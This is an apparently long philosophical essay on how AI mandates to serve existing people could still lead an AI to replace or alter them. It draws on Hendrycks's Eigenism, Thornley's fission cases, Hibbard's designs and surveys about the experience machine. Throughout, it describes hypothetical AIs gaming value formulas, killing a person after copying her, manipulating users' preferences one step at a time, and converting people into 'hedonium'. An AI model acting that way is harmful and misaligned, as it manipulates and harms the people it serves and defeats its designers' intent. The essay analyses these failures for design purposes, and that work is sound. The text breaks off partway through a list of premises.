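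The time at which the AI measures people's interests also matters. Broome objected that a person might have reason at 30 to make sure she accepts a painful treatment at 90, and reason at 90 to refuse it. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, accepts that people's interests at different times can conflict like this. He also separates interests that will exist whatever an agent does from "dependent" interests, which exist only if the agent acts in a certain way. A blissful Maria's interest in further bliss is dependent because it exists only if the AI converts her. An AI that counted satisfying that interest as a benefit would have the same incentive as one that counted making new people happy as a benefit.

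### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, extends graded concern from one person's future to everybody. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and the theory is meant to tell an AI what it has reason to care about when it can be copied, paused or merged. An agent's identity is a pattern of information, such as memories, values and relationships, and other beings carry parts of it too. The agent should maximize

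S_u = Σ c_u(i) × w(i),

where u is the pattern, w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c_u(i) is that being's connectedness to the pattern, from 0 to 1. An egoist gives a connectedness of 1 to themselves and 0 to everyone else. A utilitarian gives everyone the same.

Hendrycks proposes measuring connectedness by

c_u(i) = φ_i(u) / H(u).

H(u) is the total information in the pattern. φ_i(u) is the being's "Shapley share" of it, named after Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing credit among people who produce something together. Each person gets credit for what they add to what the others already supply. If the pattern consists of independent pieces, or "tiles", the method divides the credit for each tile equally among all who carry it.

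Suppose Maria carries all ten equal tiles of a pattern. Six are hers alone, she shares two with her husband, and she shares the last two with her husband and two neighbors. Her connectedness is (6 + 2/2 + 2/4) / 10, or 0.75. Her husband has 0.15 and each neighbor has 0.05. The shares add up to 1, and would still do so if a thousand more people learned the last two tiles.

For a public body, the pattern is the community's, including its laws, history and shared projects. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human's. A utilitarian might have to say yes, but an eigenist mayor would refuse because the machine has none of Chicago's pattern.

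An AI could have a mandate of this kind, with the pattern of present humanity in place of Chicago's. But the mandate would not treat people equally, because someone with rare knowledge and many close ties would count for more than a recluse with common habits and opinions.

### Why Hendrycks thinks this prevents replacement

Hendrycks gives two reasons why a vast population of new AIs could not outweigh the people already here. The AIs would share almost none of the community's history, and what they did share would be generic, so they would have to split the credit for it with everyone else.

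The paper's appendix works this out for a community of N members joined by M newcomers. Let *g* be the generic overlap, the fraction of the community's pattern that every newcomer and every member carries. The newcomers together receive M/(N + M) of the credit for that fraction, and the members lose the same amount. The change in value is therefore about

ΔS = M/(N + M) × *g* × (newcomers' welfare − members' welfare).

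If the newcomers' lives are barely worth living, the last term is negative, so adding them makes things worse, however many are added.

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* points out that the same reasoning recommends adding miserable people to a community that is even more miserable. If the overlap is 5 percent, members have a welfare of −100 and newcomers have a welfare of −90, the change approaches +0.5 as the number of newcomers grows. This is a well-known fault of theories that rank populations by average welfare, and it is serious for a mandate as well as for a moral theory.

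### The formula applied to hedonium

Hedonium would be much happier than the barely happy newcomers in Hendrycks's derivation. The paper does not work through the case of happier newcomers, but the formula gives the answer, because the sign of the change in the community's value depends only on whether the newcomers or the existing members have more welfare. The table shows this change for existing members with a welfare of 100 and an overlap of 5 percent, starting from a community value of 100.

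| Newcomers' welfare | As many newcomers as members | Nine times as many | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | +22.5 | +40.5 | +45 |
| 10,000 | +247.5 | +445.5 | +495 |

Hedonium with a welfare of 1,000 per being can add at most 45, however many pieces there are, because the fraction M/(N + M) never exceeds 1. But the formula doesn't limit welfare per being, and each extra unit of it can add as much as 0.05 more.

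If the AI removes the members as well, only the 5 percent carried by hedonium remains, so the hedonium's value is 0.05 times its welfare. At a welfare of 1,000 that is 50, half of what the community was worth. Above the break-even point of 2,000, the AI would prefer hedonium alone to people alone, though it would prefer both if resources allowed. With enough hedonium around, the members still contribute 95, so removing them increases total value only if their resources would raise the welfare of each hedonium mind by more than 1,900.

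Under that condition, extra minds are worth almost nothing, so the AI should design hedonium to concentrate the pleasure in a few enormous minds. In the earlier example of 8 billion people with 1,000 units each, hedonium produced 8,000 trillion units. Spread over 8 billion minds with a 5 percent overlap, the hedonium would score 50,000, compared with 1,000 for the people. If a single mind could feel all of the pleasure, the score with the same overlap would be 400 trillion.

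In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) asks whether running the same life many times is worth more than running it once. Kent notes that if repetition adds little value, an AI has less reason to fill the universe with copies of the life that is easiest to emulate. But discounting repetition may also strengthen the case for giving resources to a utility monster, because ordinary people resemble one another and the monster is unique.

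### Writing the overlap in

Hedonium that carried nothing of the community's pattern would have a connectedness of zero, and no amount of bliss would give it any weight. This is the case Hendrycks has in mind with the supercomputer in Chicago, and it is real protection. (It also means that the agony of a being with no overlap would count for nothing, as *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects.)

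The AI decides what goes into the hedonium, however. It could store the community's laws, songs and family letters in each mind, along with scans of people's memories. With the members gone, the break-even welfare is 100 divided by the overlap:

| Share of the community's pattern in the hedonium | Welfare above which it beats the original community |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 5% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 500 |
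| 50% | 200 |
| 100% | 100 |

Copying also reduces the members' credit while they are still alive. Maria gets full credit for a memory that only she carries, but only about a millionth of it once a million hedonium minds carry that memory too.

Hendrycks might reply that a stored letter is not a relationship. The paper argues that someone who plugs into a machine for pleasant experiences loses connectedness, because the machine cuts them off from the people and projects that made them who they were. That seems right about people, but the formula counts information regardless of what the carrier does with it. Designers could count only information that a mind actively uses, but an AI would then look for the least use that qualified, as it would if it were required to ensure that Maria kept remembering her past.

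Another remedy is to make extra welfare count for less as it rises, as an optional version of the theory in the appendix does to give priority to the worse off. At one setting, welfare *w* counts as the logarithm of *w* + 1. Hedonium with a 5 percent overlap would then need a welfare of about 10⁴⁰ to outweigh a community at 100. At stronger settings, the value of welfare has a ceiling, and hedonium with so little overlap could never outweigh the community. But if the hedonium carries the whole pattern, the break-even point is still 100 at every setting, because more welfare always counts for more.

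Under this version, the strength of protection can also vary from person to person. Hendrycks suggests strong protection for irreplaceable people and little for beings with a full backup. An AI could therefore reduce what it owed people by backing them up first.

### What copying does to the count

Hendrycks accepts that backups make shutting down a digital mind less serious. The paper compares an AI shutting down 999 of a thousand identical copies of itself to closing browser tabs, because the pattern survives. Shutting down copies that have lived apart for a while is different, because each has memories that the others lack.

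Applied to Maria, this formula gives the AI a reason to kill her. If she has a welfare of 100 and the AI makes an exact copy with a welfare of 1,000, each gets half the credit for her pattern, and the value is 550. Killing Maria raises it to 1,000. Hendrycks says that digital reconstruction should be a safety net and not a substitute for living people, but the formula would need an extra rule to ensure that.

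Copies pose a different difficulty for a person-affecting mandate, because applying it requires deciding which of them already existed. Suppose a city has a million people, including Maria, each with one unit of resources and 1,000 units of welfare ahead. The AI could split Maria into a million blissful continuers, people who each carry on her mental life. Everyone else in the city would die, and each continuer would receive one unit of resources and get a million units of welfare from it.

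| How many of the continuers count as existing | Value of splitting Maria | Value of leaving the city alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 billion |
| One, or each at a millionth | 1 million | 1 billion |
| All | 1 trillion | 1 billion |

Only the last answer requires sacrificing the city, but Thornley argues in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that the other answers fail the person whom a person-affecting view is supposed to serve.

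### Thornley's fission argument

In Thornley's main case, Anna's life has a welfare of 80 if she stays whole. If surgeons divide her brain and put each half in a replica of her body, her welfare is 70 before the operation, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, have 100 each after it.

If Lefty and Righty count as newcomers, the only change that matters is Anna's drop from 80 to 70, which counts against the operation or at least makes it permissible to refuse. Yet Anna would gain from the operation if only Lefty survived it, and, as with the division of Maria's brain, a second survivor doesn't seem to take away what matters. The split therefore seems better for Anna and good for the other two. In Maria's case, an AI that counted none of the continuers would treat a split as her death and would then owe nothing to a million people who all remember being her.

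Choosing one continuer as the real Maria would be arbitrary if they were all alike. The mandate could share her weight among them instead, and Thornley tests this with two ways of splitting Anna:

| | No split | Unequal split | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna before the split | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | – | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | – | 10 | 60 |
| **Score with each continuer at half weight** | **80** | **60** | **70** |

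The unequal split seems better for Anna than no split, because she would have 100 with Lefty alone, and Righty's life is also worth living. The equal split seems better than the unequal one, because its total is higher and no one does badly. So the equal split should be better for Anna than no split, but it comes out worse if each life counts at half weight.

Sharing weight also gives the wrong result in cases of suffering. In another of Thornley's examples, Lefty will exist alone at −100 unless Anna arranges for Righty to exist too. If she does, Lefty falls to −180 and Righty has −10. The average rises from −100 to −95, though Anna seems to have made her future much worse.

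Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, support the claim that a second good continuer makes things better for the original person. They start with a case in which Lefty is the only continuer and lives for 40 years. Adding a Righty who lives for 20 good years shouldn't make this worse for the original person, and extending Righty's life to 40 years makes it better. Two continuers who live for 40 years each are therefore better for that person than one. They note that if the benefits simply add up, uploading followed by an explosion of splits would be "prudentially good in the extreme".

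That leaves counting every continuer in full, which brings back the problems that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid. An AI that summed their welfare would replace one wonderful life worth 1,000 with 1,001 continuers whose lives were worth 1 each. It might make another happy continuer of Maria when it could have relieved someone else's pain. It could also fill the universe with bliss without creating new people, because copies of a single citizen would all count as existing people.

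Thornley concludes that person-affecting views retain little advantage over impersonal ones. The narrower consequence for designers is that a mandate to serve "existing people" does not limit the number of beneficiaries unless it includes a rule for what happens when one of them divides.

### Replies open to defenders

Defenders can say that splitting, unlike creating strangers, at least benefits someone who already exists. That distinction is fair when any loss falls on Maria alone. But it doesn't help her neighbors, and in Thornley's most troubling cases one person is multiplied while another goes without help.

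They can also attribute the problem to summing. Thornley replies that supporters of impersonal views could drop summing just as easily, so dropping it gives no reason to prefer a person-affecting view. That matters when choosing between theories, but designers only need the mandate to work. If the mandate guarantees each person in the city a minimum that includes continued life, the AI can't sacrifice them for Maria's continuers, however many it counts.

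Some philosophers would count the people differently. On one proposal, Lefty and Righty both existed all along, sharing Anna's body, so the split creates nobody. If both count even when no split happens, a life at −100 already contains two sufferers at −100, and splitting it into two lives at −99 looks like an improvement. Thornley objects that the split nearly doubles the suffering for no gain. On another proposal, all the continuers are one person with many bodies. Hurting Lefty to help Righty would then be no more objectionable than hurting Anna on Monday to help her on Tuesday.

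McMahan's account offers a more practical limit. He thinks psychological connections must run through the same functioning brain tissue, so he would have no self-interested reason to care about the future of a perfect replica of himself. Scanned copies of Maria would then be newcomers with no claim to her place on the list. This rules out mass copying by computer, but it also excludes people who had uploaded themselves willingly. It might still allow mass copying by brain division. If an AI could divide a brain and regrow the missing half of each part, twenty rounds would turn one person into more than a million.

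Kent's "replication futility", the idea that repeating an identical life adds no value, would make a million identical continuers count as one. Kent argues that tiny differences shouldn't matter much either, and that an AI would otherwise introduce small variations to get around the rule. Designers would need a measure of how different two lives are, which Kent does not claim to have. They would also need to accept, as few people would, that torturing two identical continuers is no worse than torturing one.

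I think a better rule would separate what continuers may claim from how much their lives matter. Maria's continuers could jointly inherit her one guaranteed share of resources, while the AI still counted each one's pain in full. She could then divide without taking anything from her neighbors. The AI might still have reason to divide her, since a million tiny blissful minds could get a thousand times as much pleasure from her share as she does. No method of counting settles whether it may do so without her agreement.

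## Judging a change by the values the person has now

The AI could also decide whether to convert Maria by checking whether she would accept the outcome, given the values she has today. It would then not need to work out whether the result would still be her. She loves her husband and cares about her work, so she would probably give permanent bliss a low score. The blissful Maria might give it the highest possible score, but the AI would ignore that score.

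### Scoring the future with present values

Hibbard built this rule into the design that asks everyone on a fixed list to score possible futures. In 2001, he had suggested that an AI learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. Such an AI could get its reward by altering people to always look happy. Asking people to rate their lives doesn't solve the problem if the AI uses the ratings they would give after it has acted, because it could operate on their brains until they gave everything the top score of 1.

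Hibbard's solution is to have people judge the future as they are now. The AI runs two copies of its model of the world, one set in the present and one at a later date. It builds a moving display of the later world, with sound, and lets the model of present Maria explore it, much as she might explore a video game. When she has seen enough, she scores her life there from 0 to 1. Her answer might differ from one run to the next, so the AI averages the answers according to how likely each one is. Suppose the results are these:

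| Maria's future | Score by her present values | Score by the values she would have then |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life in better health | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Permanent bliss | 0.1 | 1 |

Making her easier to please raises only the scores in the last column, so an AI that used that column would convert her, and one that used the middle column would not.

Hibbard accepts that people judge a future less accurately by looking at it than by living in it, but expects most people to recognize a catastrophe when they see one. Bliss is harder to judge this way. From the outside, a blissful mind might look like a patient in a coma. If the display let Maria feel the bliss, a few seconds might change the values she was using to judge it. The display also covers only a short period at the end, so she might not see what the AI had done to get her there.

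### When present values go out of date

To keep people from living under outdated values, Hibbard's AI records everyone's values again from time to time, perhaps at every step, whether or not the values it currently serves favor doing so. With each update, it adopts any changes since the last one. The AI has no reason to change Maria's values just to raise her score, but it may change them while doing something else. For example, a treatment for anxiety that she asked for might leave her a little less attached to her work, and after the next update the AI would serve her changed values.

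Never updating the preferences an AI serves causes other problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight objectives for an AI that can influence those preferences, including one that scores everything by the person's initial preferences. In the paper's main example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he wants to see only when he is a believer. If he starts as a skeptic, the AI leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer and later happens to lose interest, the AI draws him back in, because it still judges by his initial preferences.

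In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that judges outcomes by his initial preferences encourages him. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps him writing poetry. So an AI that serves people's present values may still have a reason to change those people, and the changed people may be miserable.

The paper finds that using later preferences is worse in a different way. If each moment is scored by Bob's preferences at that moment, his first exposure to conspiracy theories loses 100 points and each later one gains 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn him into a believer. If every moment is scored by his final preferences, the AI will do this even when it plans only one step ahead. Kanwal and Tran also use the final point of view in one of their tests, which is whether people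 at the end of a period would support how things had gone. The blissful Maria would readily support what had happened to her, so their separate limits on the AI's influence would have to protect her.

### A pill that replaces what someone cares about

St. Jules argues in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* that changing people's values against their will can be worse for them even if they end up happier. The essay adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined being married to Sam, close to family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these attachments and make him want only to read about science. He would leave Sam, live modestly off savings and read all day. His life would go better by every measure of subjective well-being, including how fully he satisfied his desires.

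If more well-being over a lifetime is always better for someone, Arneson should take the pill. Other people would even have some reason to make him take it, leaving aside side effects such as a loss of trust. On this view, his love for Sam matters only for the satisfaction it brings, and a new interest can bring more. St. Jules compares this to Singer's replaceability argument, except that what gets replaced is a desire within one life rather than a separate being. John Rawls objected that such views turn people into "bare persons", who would give up any attachment or loyalty for greater overall satisfaction.

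Parfit imagines that someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. You always have a supply, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the drug greatly improves your life, although you didn't want it and will always regret it. An AI that accepted this theory could raise everyone's welfare without hedonium, by giving each person one strong, simple desire and satisfying it every day.

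### Counting only the preferences people already have

Preference-affecting views avoid this result. They favor satisfying the preferences people have, but are neutral about creating new preferences and satisfying those. Suppose the satisfaction of Arneson's present desires would be worth 900 without the pill and 100 with it, and the pill would add new satisfied desires worth 5,000. The pill raises his total from 900 to 5,100 if all his desires count, but lowers it from 900 to 100 if only his present desires count, however satisfying the new ones are. The safeguard protects existing people from hedonium in the same way.

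These views come in the same varieties as person-affecting views. The presentist and necessitarian versions reject the pill. A weak actualist version would permit taking it, because the science reader would be glad of it, and would also permit refusing it.

One objection is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A man who refuses to see a dentist may be ignoring pain he will certainly feel. St. Jules agrees that others can know better in such cases, because the man will mind the pain whether or not he thinks about it now. But Arneson isn't ignoring anything like that when he refuses the pill, because the desires that would favor it will exist only if he takes it.

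St. Jules also appeals to the "Platinum Rule" of treating others as they would want to be treated. One commenter asked which point in time the wishes should come from. If the rule means people's wishes now, the AI must ignore changes that are coming anyway, such as a teenager's future wish for an education. If it means the wishes they would have without interference, the AI has no reason to warn a man about to swallow the pill by mistake, because he would soon be glad he took it. St. Jules is not fully convinced of the rule, but still thinks that adding new preferences differs from weighing ones a person will have anyway. An AI could warn the man because of his present wishes and still plan for the teenager's later ones, but its designers would need a rule that covers both cases.

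The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a different explanation of what is wrong with the pill: "the more you manipulate my values, the less the future person is me." On this view, the pill benefits Arneson only if the gain in welfare outweighs the loss of identity. St. Jules replied that people don't become someone else when they stop loving a partner, so a manipulation could destroy what matters most to a person while leaving their identity mostly intact. Like McMahan's graded account, Chappell's view would let a large enough gain in pleasure make up for the loss of identity. A mixed view that St. Jules considers, which permits manipulation only when the gain passes some threshold, has the same weakness.

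Chappell also pointed out that replacing desires can be good, as when parents help a child develop new interests. St. Jules answered that children already want to be happy and are already disposed to enjoy some activities, so their parents are mostly helping them discover what they like. This is plausible for piano lessons, but Maria's brain is presumably disposed to enjoy bliss too. If hidden dispositions count as present preferences, an AI could describe converting her as helping her discover what she already liked.

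Someone could instead accept that the pill would be good for Arneson but forbid giving it to him by force. St. Jules objects that such a rule gives nobody a reason to stop another person from forcing it on him. An AI under the same rule would never drug Maria, but it might let another AI drug her.

### What people say about the experience machine

Several surveys give some idea of how people would judge a life of artificial pleasure by their present values. Most use the "experience machine", which Robert Nozick described in 1974. It stimulates a person's brain to give them whatever experiences they want, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank, unaware that the experiences are artificial. Nozick expected most people to refuse it, and many philosophers took this as proof that people care about more than how their lives feel.

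Most people do refuse. In a survey of first-year marketing and philosophy students, 66 of 79 chose reality (Weijers 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*). But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored some part of the set-up, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

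Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and to choose whether to leave. One group heard nothing about their real lives. A second heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had 24 students.

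Weijers then tried to design a scenario in which neither choice was more familiar than the other. Students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017, *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*) kept the stranger but made both lives equally pleasant. Weijers (2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) asked adults in the United States about entering a machine themselves, and told one group that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

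| Question | Respondents | Chose reality | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine? (Nozick's version) | 79 students | 84% | 16% |
| Leave the machine? Nothing known about reality | 24 students | 54% | 46% |
| Leave for a prison? | 24 students | 13% | 87% |
| Leave for a rich life in Monaco? | 24 students | 50% | 50% |
| Which is best for the stranger? Machine far more pleasant | about 80 students | 45% | 55% |
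| Which is best for the stranger? Equal pleasure | 81 adults online | 90% | 10% |
| Enter the machine? (2018 version) | 140 adults online | 58% | 42% |
| Enter after family and friends have? | 101 adults online | 32% | 68% |

De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives a simple example. Experimenters randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a free swap, and only about a tenth accepted. In a 2025 chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard still holds that this bias and a dislike of risk may influence people's choices about the machine.

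The bias seems to explain some of the refusals, but not most. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's version and the first stranger case. Weijers attributes about 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for someone else, and 12 to removing the familiar option. De Brigard's students also had a reason to stay that was unrelated to habit, because leaving the machine meant losing everyone they knew. The philosopher Basil Smith made this criticism in 2011, and Weijers's 2018 results support it, since far more people would enter once their family and friends had gone.

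Rowland's result is the best evidence that people value reality for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because respondents could not say that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. Still, even a weak preference could settle a choice between equally pleasant lives, and hedonium would offer far more pleasure than ordinary life.

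Status quo bias is a distortion to remove if the question is whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life good. An AI that serves people's present values has less reason to remove it. Maria's attachment to her own husband, rather than to an equally pleasant substitute, is one of the values the AI is supposed to serve. Fear of the unfamiliar is different, because she might lose it if she knew more. The surveys don't separate attachment from fear well, and they suggest that a large minority might choose artificial pleasure even now.

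The answer also depends heavily on when the AI asks. In Weijers's study, 84 percent of students refused to enter the experience machine, but only 54 percent of De Brigard's students would have left it for a real life they knew nothing about. Although these were different people answering different questions, an AI that converted people first and asked them afterward could expect much more approval than one that asked beforehand.

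### Consent at each step

Asking before every change doesn't solve the problem if the AI makes many small changes. Suppose ten steps separate Maria's present life from permanent bliss. She would like to be somewhat more contented but dreads the end of the path, so she values a life *g* steps closer to bliss at *g* − *g*²/4 compared with the one she has:

| Steps closer to bliss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
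|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Maria as she is now | +0.75 | +1 | +0.75 | 0 | −1.25 | −15 |

If her values shift along with her life, the same table applies again after each step. The AI offers one step at a time, and each time she sees a gain of 0.75 and agrees. After ten sincere agreements, she is in a state she would have rated −15 at the start. By then she would rate going back −35, so if asked, she would say she doesn't regret the changes.

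People might readily accept the first steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing how they perceive the world. Acceptance rose from 29 to 53 percent. If the AI converted only volunteers, their friends and relatives would have fewer loved ones left, and Weijers's results suggest that many of them would then volunteer too.

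Conversations with the AI companions in Hibbard's design could also shift the values that the AI records. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied people who compare examples of an AI's behavior so that it can learn what they want. Researchers trained some of them to judge each example by the total reward the AI earned in it. When these people later did a different task, their preferences still shifted toward that way of judging. Training in a more complicated method had no such effect, perhaps because it tired people out. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which long use of a system gradually turns its objectives into its users' preferences.

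One way to stop the sequence is to ask Maria at the start about where it would end and bind the AI to her answer. She would accept four steps at most. But people also bind an AI in this way and later change their minds for good reasons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget the rule and order her some. It is hard to say which instruction the assistant should follow.

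The paper proposes that the AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person it could bring about would like the plan at least as much as doing nothing. In Maria's case this also allows up to four steps, because her original self objects to anything further and her later selves don't object to stopping there. In Bob's case it allows nothing, because the skeptic and the believer want opposite things. The paper accepts that the rule is often too cautious. The rule would probably become even more cautious as AI improved, because an AI that could turn Maria into almost anyone would need a plan acceptable to all of those possible selves.

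Designers could give the original Maria a narrower veto over only a few changes, such as losing all her relationships or her ability to make plans, and let the rest of her values update. This would leave her free to grow up, change careers or lose her faith. It would also stop the AI well before permanent bliss, however many times she agreed along the way. She might one day have good reasons to lift the veto, and the AI would then have to judge whether she had reached them on her own.

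## What the safeguard costs, and other grounds for the same protection

A veto can protect Maria because she already exists when the AI asks what she wants. The AI can't ask people who haven't been born yet, and a mandate to serve only existing people gives future people's welfare no weight. This is a serious drawback of the safeguard, because an AI powerful enough to make hedonium could also do enormous damage to later generations.

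### People who owe their lives to a bad policy

Parfit compares three women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment, her child will die of a disease at 40 instead of living to 80. Refusing the treatment would clearly wrong the child. Any child Sarah has will die of the disease at 40, but most people think it is acceptable for her to have one, since its life would be well worth living. Clare will have a child with the disease if she conceives now. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think Clare should wait. But if she doesn't, she makes nobody worse off, because her child will have a good life and would otherwise never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

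It arises for whole populations too, because small changes in parents' lives change which children they conceive. Suppose an AI has to choose between two energy policies that would lead to entirely different people being alive in 200 years:

| Welfare per person | Clean energy | Cheap energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive now | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 8 billion people alive in 200 years | 900 | 300 |

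An AI that serves only existing people chooses cheap energy. This gains them 8 billion units, but later people end up with 4.8 trillion fewer than the people who would have lived in their place under the other policy. The AI never counts these later people if its list of whom to serve is fixed, and if the list is updated as people are born, it counts them only after the damage is done. A necessitarian AI would also ignore them, because it counts only people who exist under both policies, and none of them do.

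Parfit doubts that we can solve the problem by saying that the cheap policy violates later people's rights. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah violates nobody's rights. If Clare acts wrongly, it is because she could have had a healthier child instead. This argument seems right about Clare, but it is less convincing about a policy whose floods or poisons kill people. Those people might have a right not to be killed, even by a policy without which they would never have existed.

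The philosopher David Boonin accepts that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. He compares Clare's choice to failing to donate money that would save a distant child, which most people regret but don't condemn. He admits that his view is harder to believe when applied to an energy policy that makes people slightly richer now but kills tens of thousands in 500 years.

Parfit proposes instead that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would harm nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. This principle is reasonable for people, but in an AI's mandate it could require the first stage of a two-stage replacement. Building 80 billion blissful minds out of unused matter would take nothing from the humans, and not building them would leave total wellbeing much lower.

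Other philosophers hold what Parfit calls a Two-Tier View, on which bad effects on later people matter less when they make no particular person worse off. Designers could follow this view by giving later people a small weight. In the energy example, the weight would have to exceed 1/600 to rule out the cheap policy. But in the example of 8 billion people and an equal mass of hedonium, the AI replaces everyone at any weight above 1/1,000.

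Designers could avoid this by setting a minimum standard. They would forbid any plan that leaves later people with less than, say, 800 units each on average, and give no credit for anything above that. This would rule out the cheap policy but allow the clean one. It wouldn't give the AI any more reason to create hedonium, because the AI still wouldn't count happy new lives as a benefit. It would also partly address Hubinger's worry that the living might treat later people unjustly. But the AI could satisfy the rule most easily by making sure that nobody came later.

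### A thousand years and no children

Parfit imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses it, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thinks this would probably be very much worse than a future with more people, given what later generations could achieve over millions of years.

A presentist mandate provides no welfare grounds for objecting to a childless future if that future is best for everyone alive now. The AI would choose it even if the alternative were nearly as good for them. For example, if one treatment gave people 1,000 years without children and another gave them 990 years with children, the AI would choose the first unless childlessness reduced their welfare by more than ten years' worth. Under wide person-affecting principles, the missing generations would count as a loss, but most of those principles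 also favor replacing people with hedonium.

Whether the end of humanity is bad in itself is a separate question from whether it harms anyone. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views by how they evaluate each. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or early death. On further-loss views, the loss of everything that could have come later is also bad. On pro-extinctionist views, the world would be better without people, though most of their supporters reject killing as a means.

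| How an AI ends humanity | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Most pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Terrible | Terrible, and the lost future may be worse still | The killing is terrible, the result an improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Terrible, if a painless death harms the person who dies | Very bad even if it doesn't | Wrong if it cuts lives short, though the result is an improvement |
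| Persuades everyone, by good arguments, not to have children | Not bad | Still very bad | Good |

An AI with a presentist mandate acts as if an equivalence view were true. Torres broadly accepts such a view and doesn't find it complacent, since the death of 8 billion people would be an almost unimaginable catastrophe even without any lost future. Torres also thinks that knowing humanity was about to end might cause a special despair, because people could no longer tell each other that it wasn't the end of the world. A presentist AI would count that despair, but it could relieve it without preventing the extinction.

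Designers could add a rule against human extinction, but they would have to define "human" carefully. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status. An AI that killed everyone but left digital minds to carry on might not cause human extinction under either definition. Under a narrower definition, the AI could still obey the rule by keeping a few thousand people on an island and replacing the rest. A rule against extinction protects a species, so it can only supplement a mandate that protects people.

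### Whether favoring the living is arbitrary

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, thinks that many people who want to delay AI for the sake of the long-term future are really favoring their own species. An AI that wiped out humanity might build a civilization with as much happiness as a human one, yet they often treat AI like an asteroid that would leave nothing behind. Every human generation already dies and leaves the world to new people, and Barnett argues that an impartial utilitarian has no reason to prefer human successors without evidence that AIs would lack feelings or create less welfare.

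A critic replied that equating the value of an AI civilization with that of a human one is a strong claim that needs evidence. Barnett answered that an AI civilization could turn out to be much better or much worse, and that people should suspend judgment. That seems fair in theory, but uncertainty in both directions is also a reason not to do something irreversible.

Barnett still thinks that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. To separate concern for those people from concern for the species, Barnett imagines two futures. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans take their place. Barnett expects most people to prefer the first, even though humanity goes extinct in it.

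The safeguard has the same priorities, so the charge of favoring a species mostly does not apply to it. (Like Bostrom, Barnett counts the people who would die during a delay. He estimates that a ten-year pause could lead to 680 million additional deaths if AI would otherwise have ended ordinary deaths.) But the mandate does favor people who are alive at a particular time, and it is hard to see why being alive then should make someone matter more.

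One defense appeals to ordinary partiality. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify, but defends preferring humans anyway, as people prefer their own families. Nobody would sterilize their relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier strangers. A commenter objected that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and work hard to suppress it. An inborn preference therefore needs further support.

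A trustee may favor the heirs because the trustee holds power on their behalf. An AI that controls living people's bodies and resources is in a similar position. But a trustee who may spend the whole fund on the heirs may not rob the neighbors for them. The analogy therefore supports refusing to make hedonium, since the refusal harms no one who already exists, but it doesn't support mistreating digital minds once they exist or leaving later people a ruined planet.

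### Shiller's case for artificial successors

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create beings with much better lives. The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody could fulfill.
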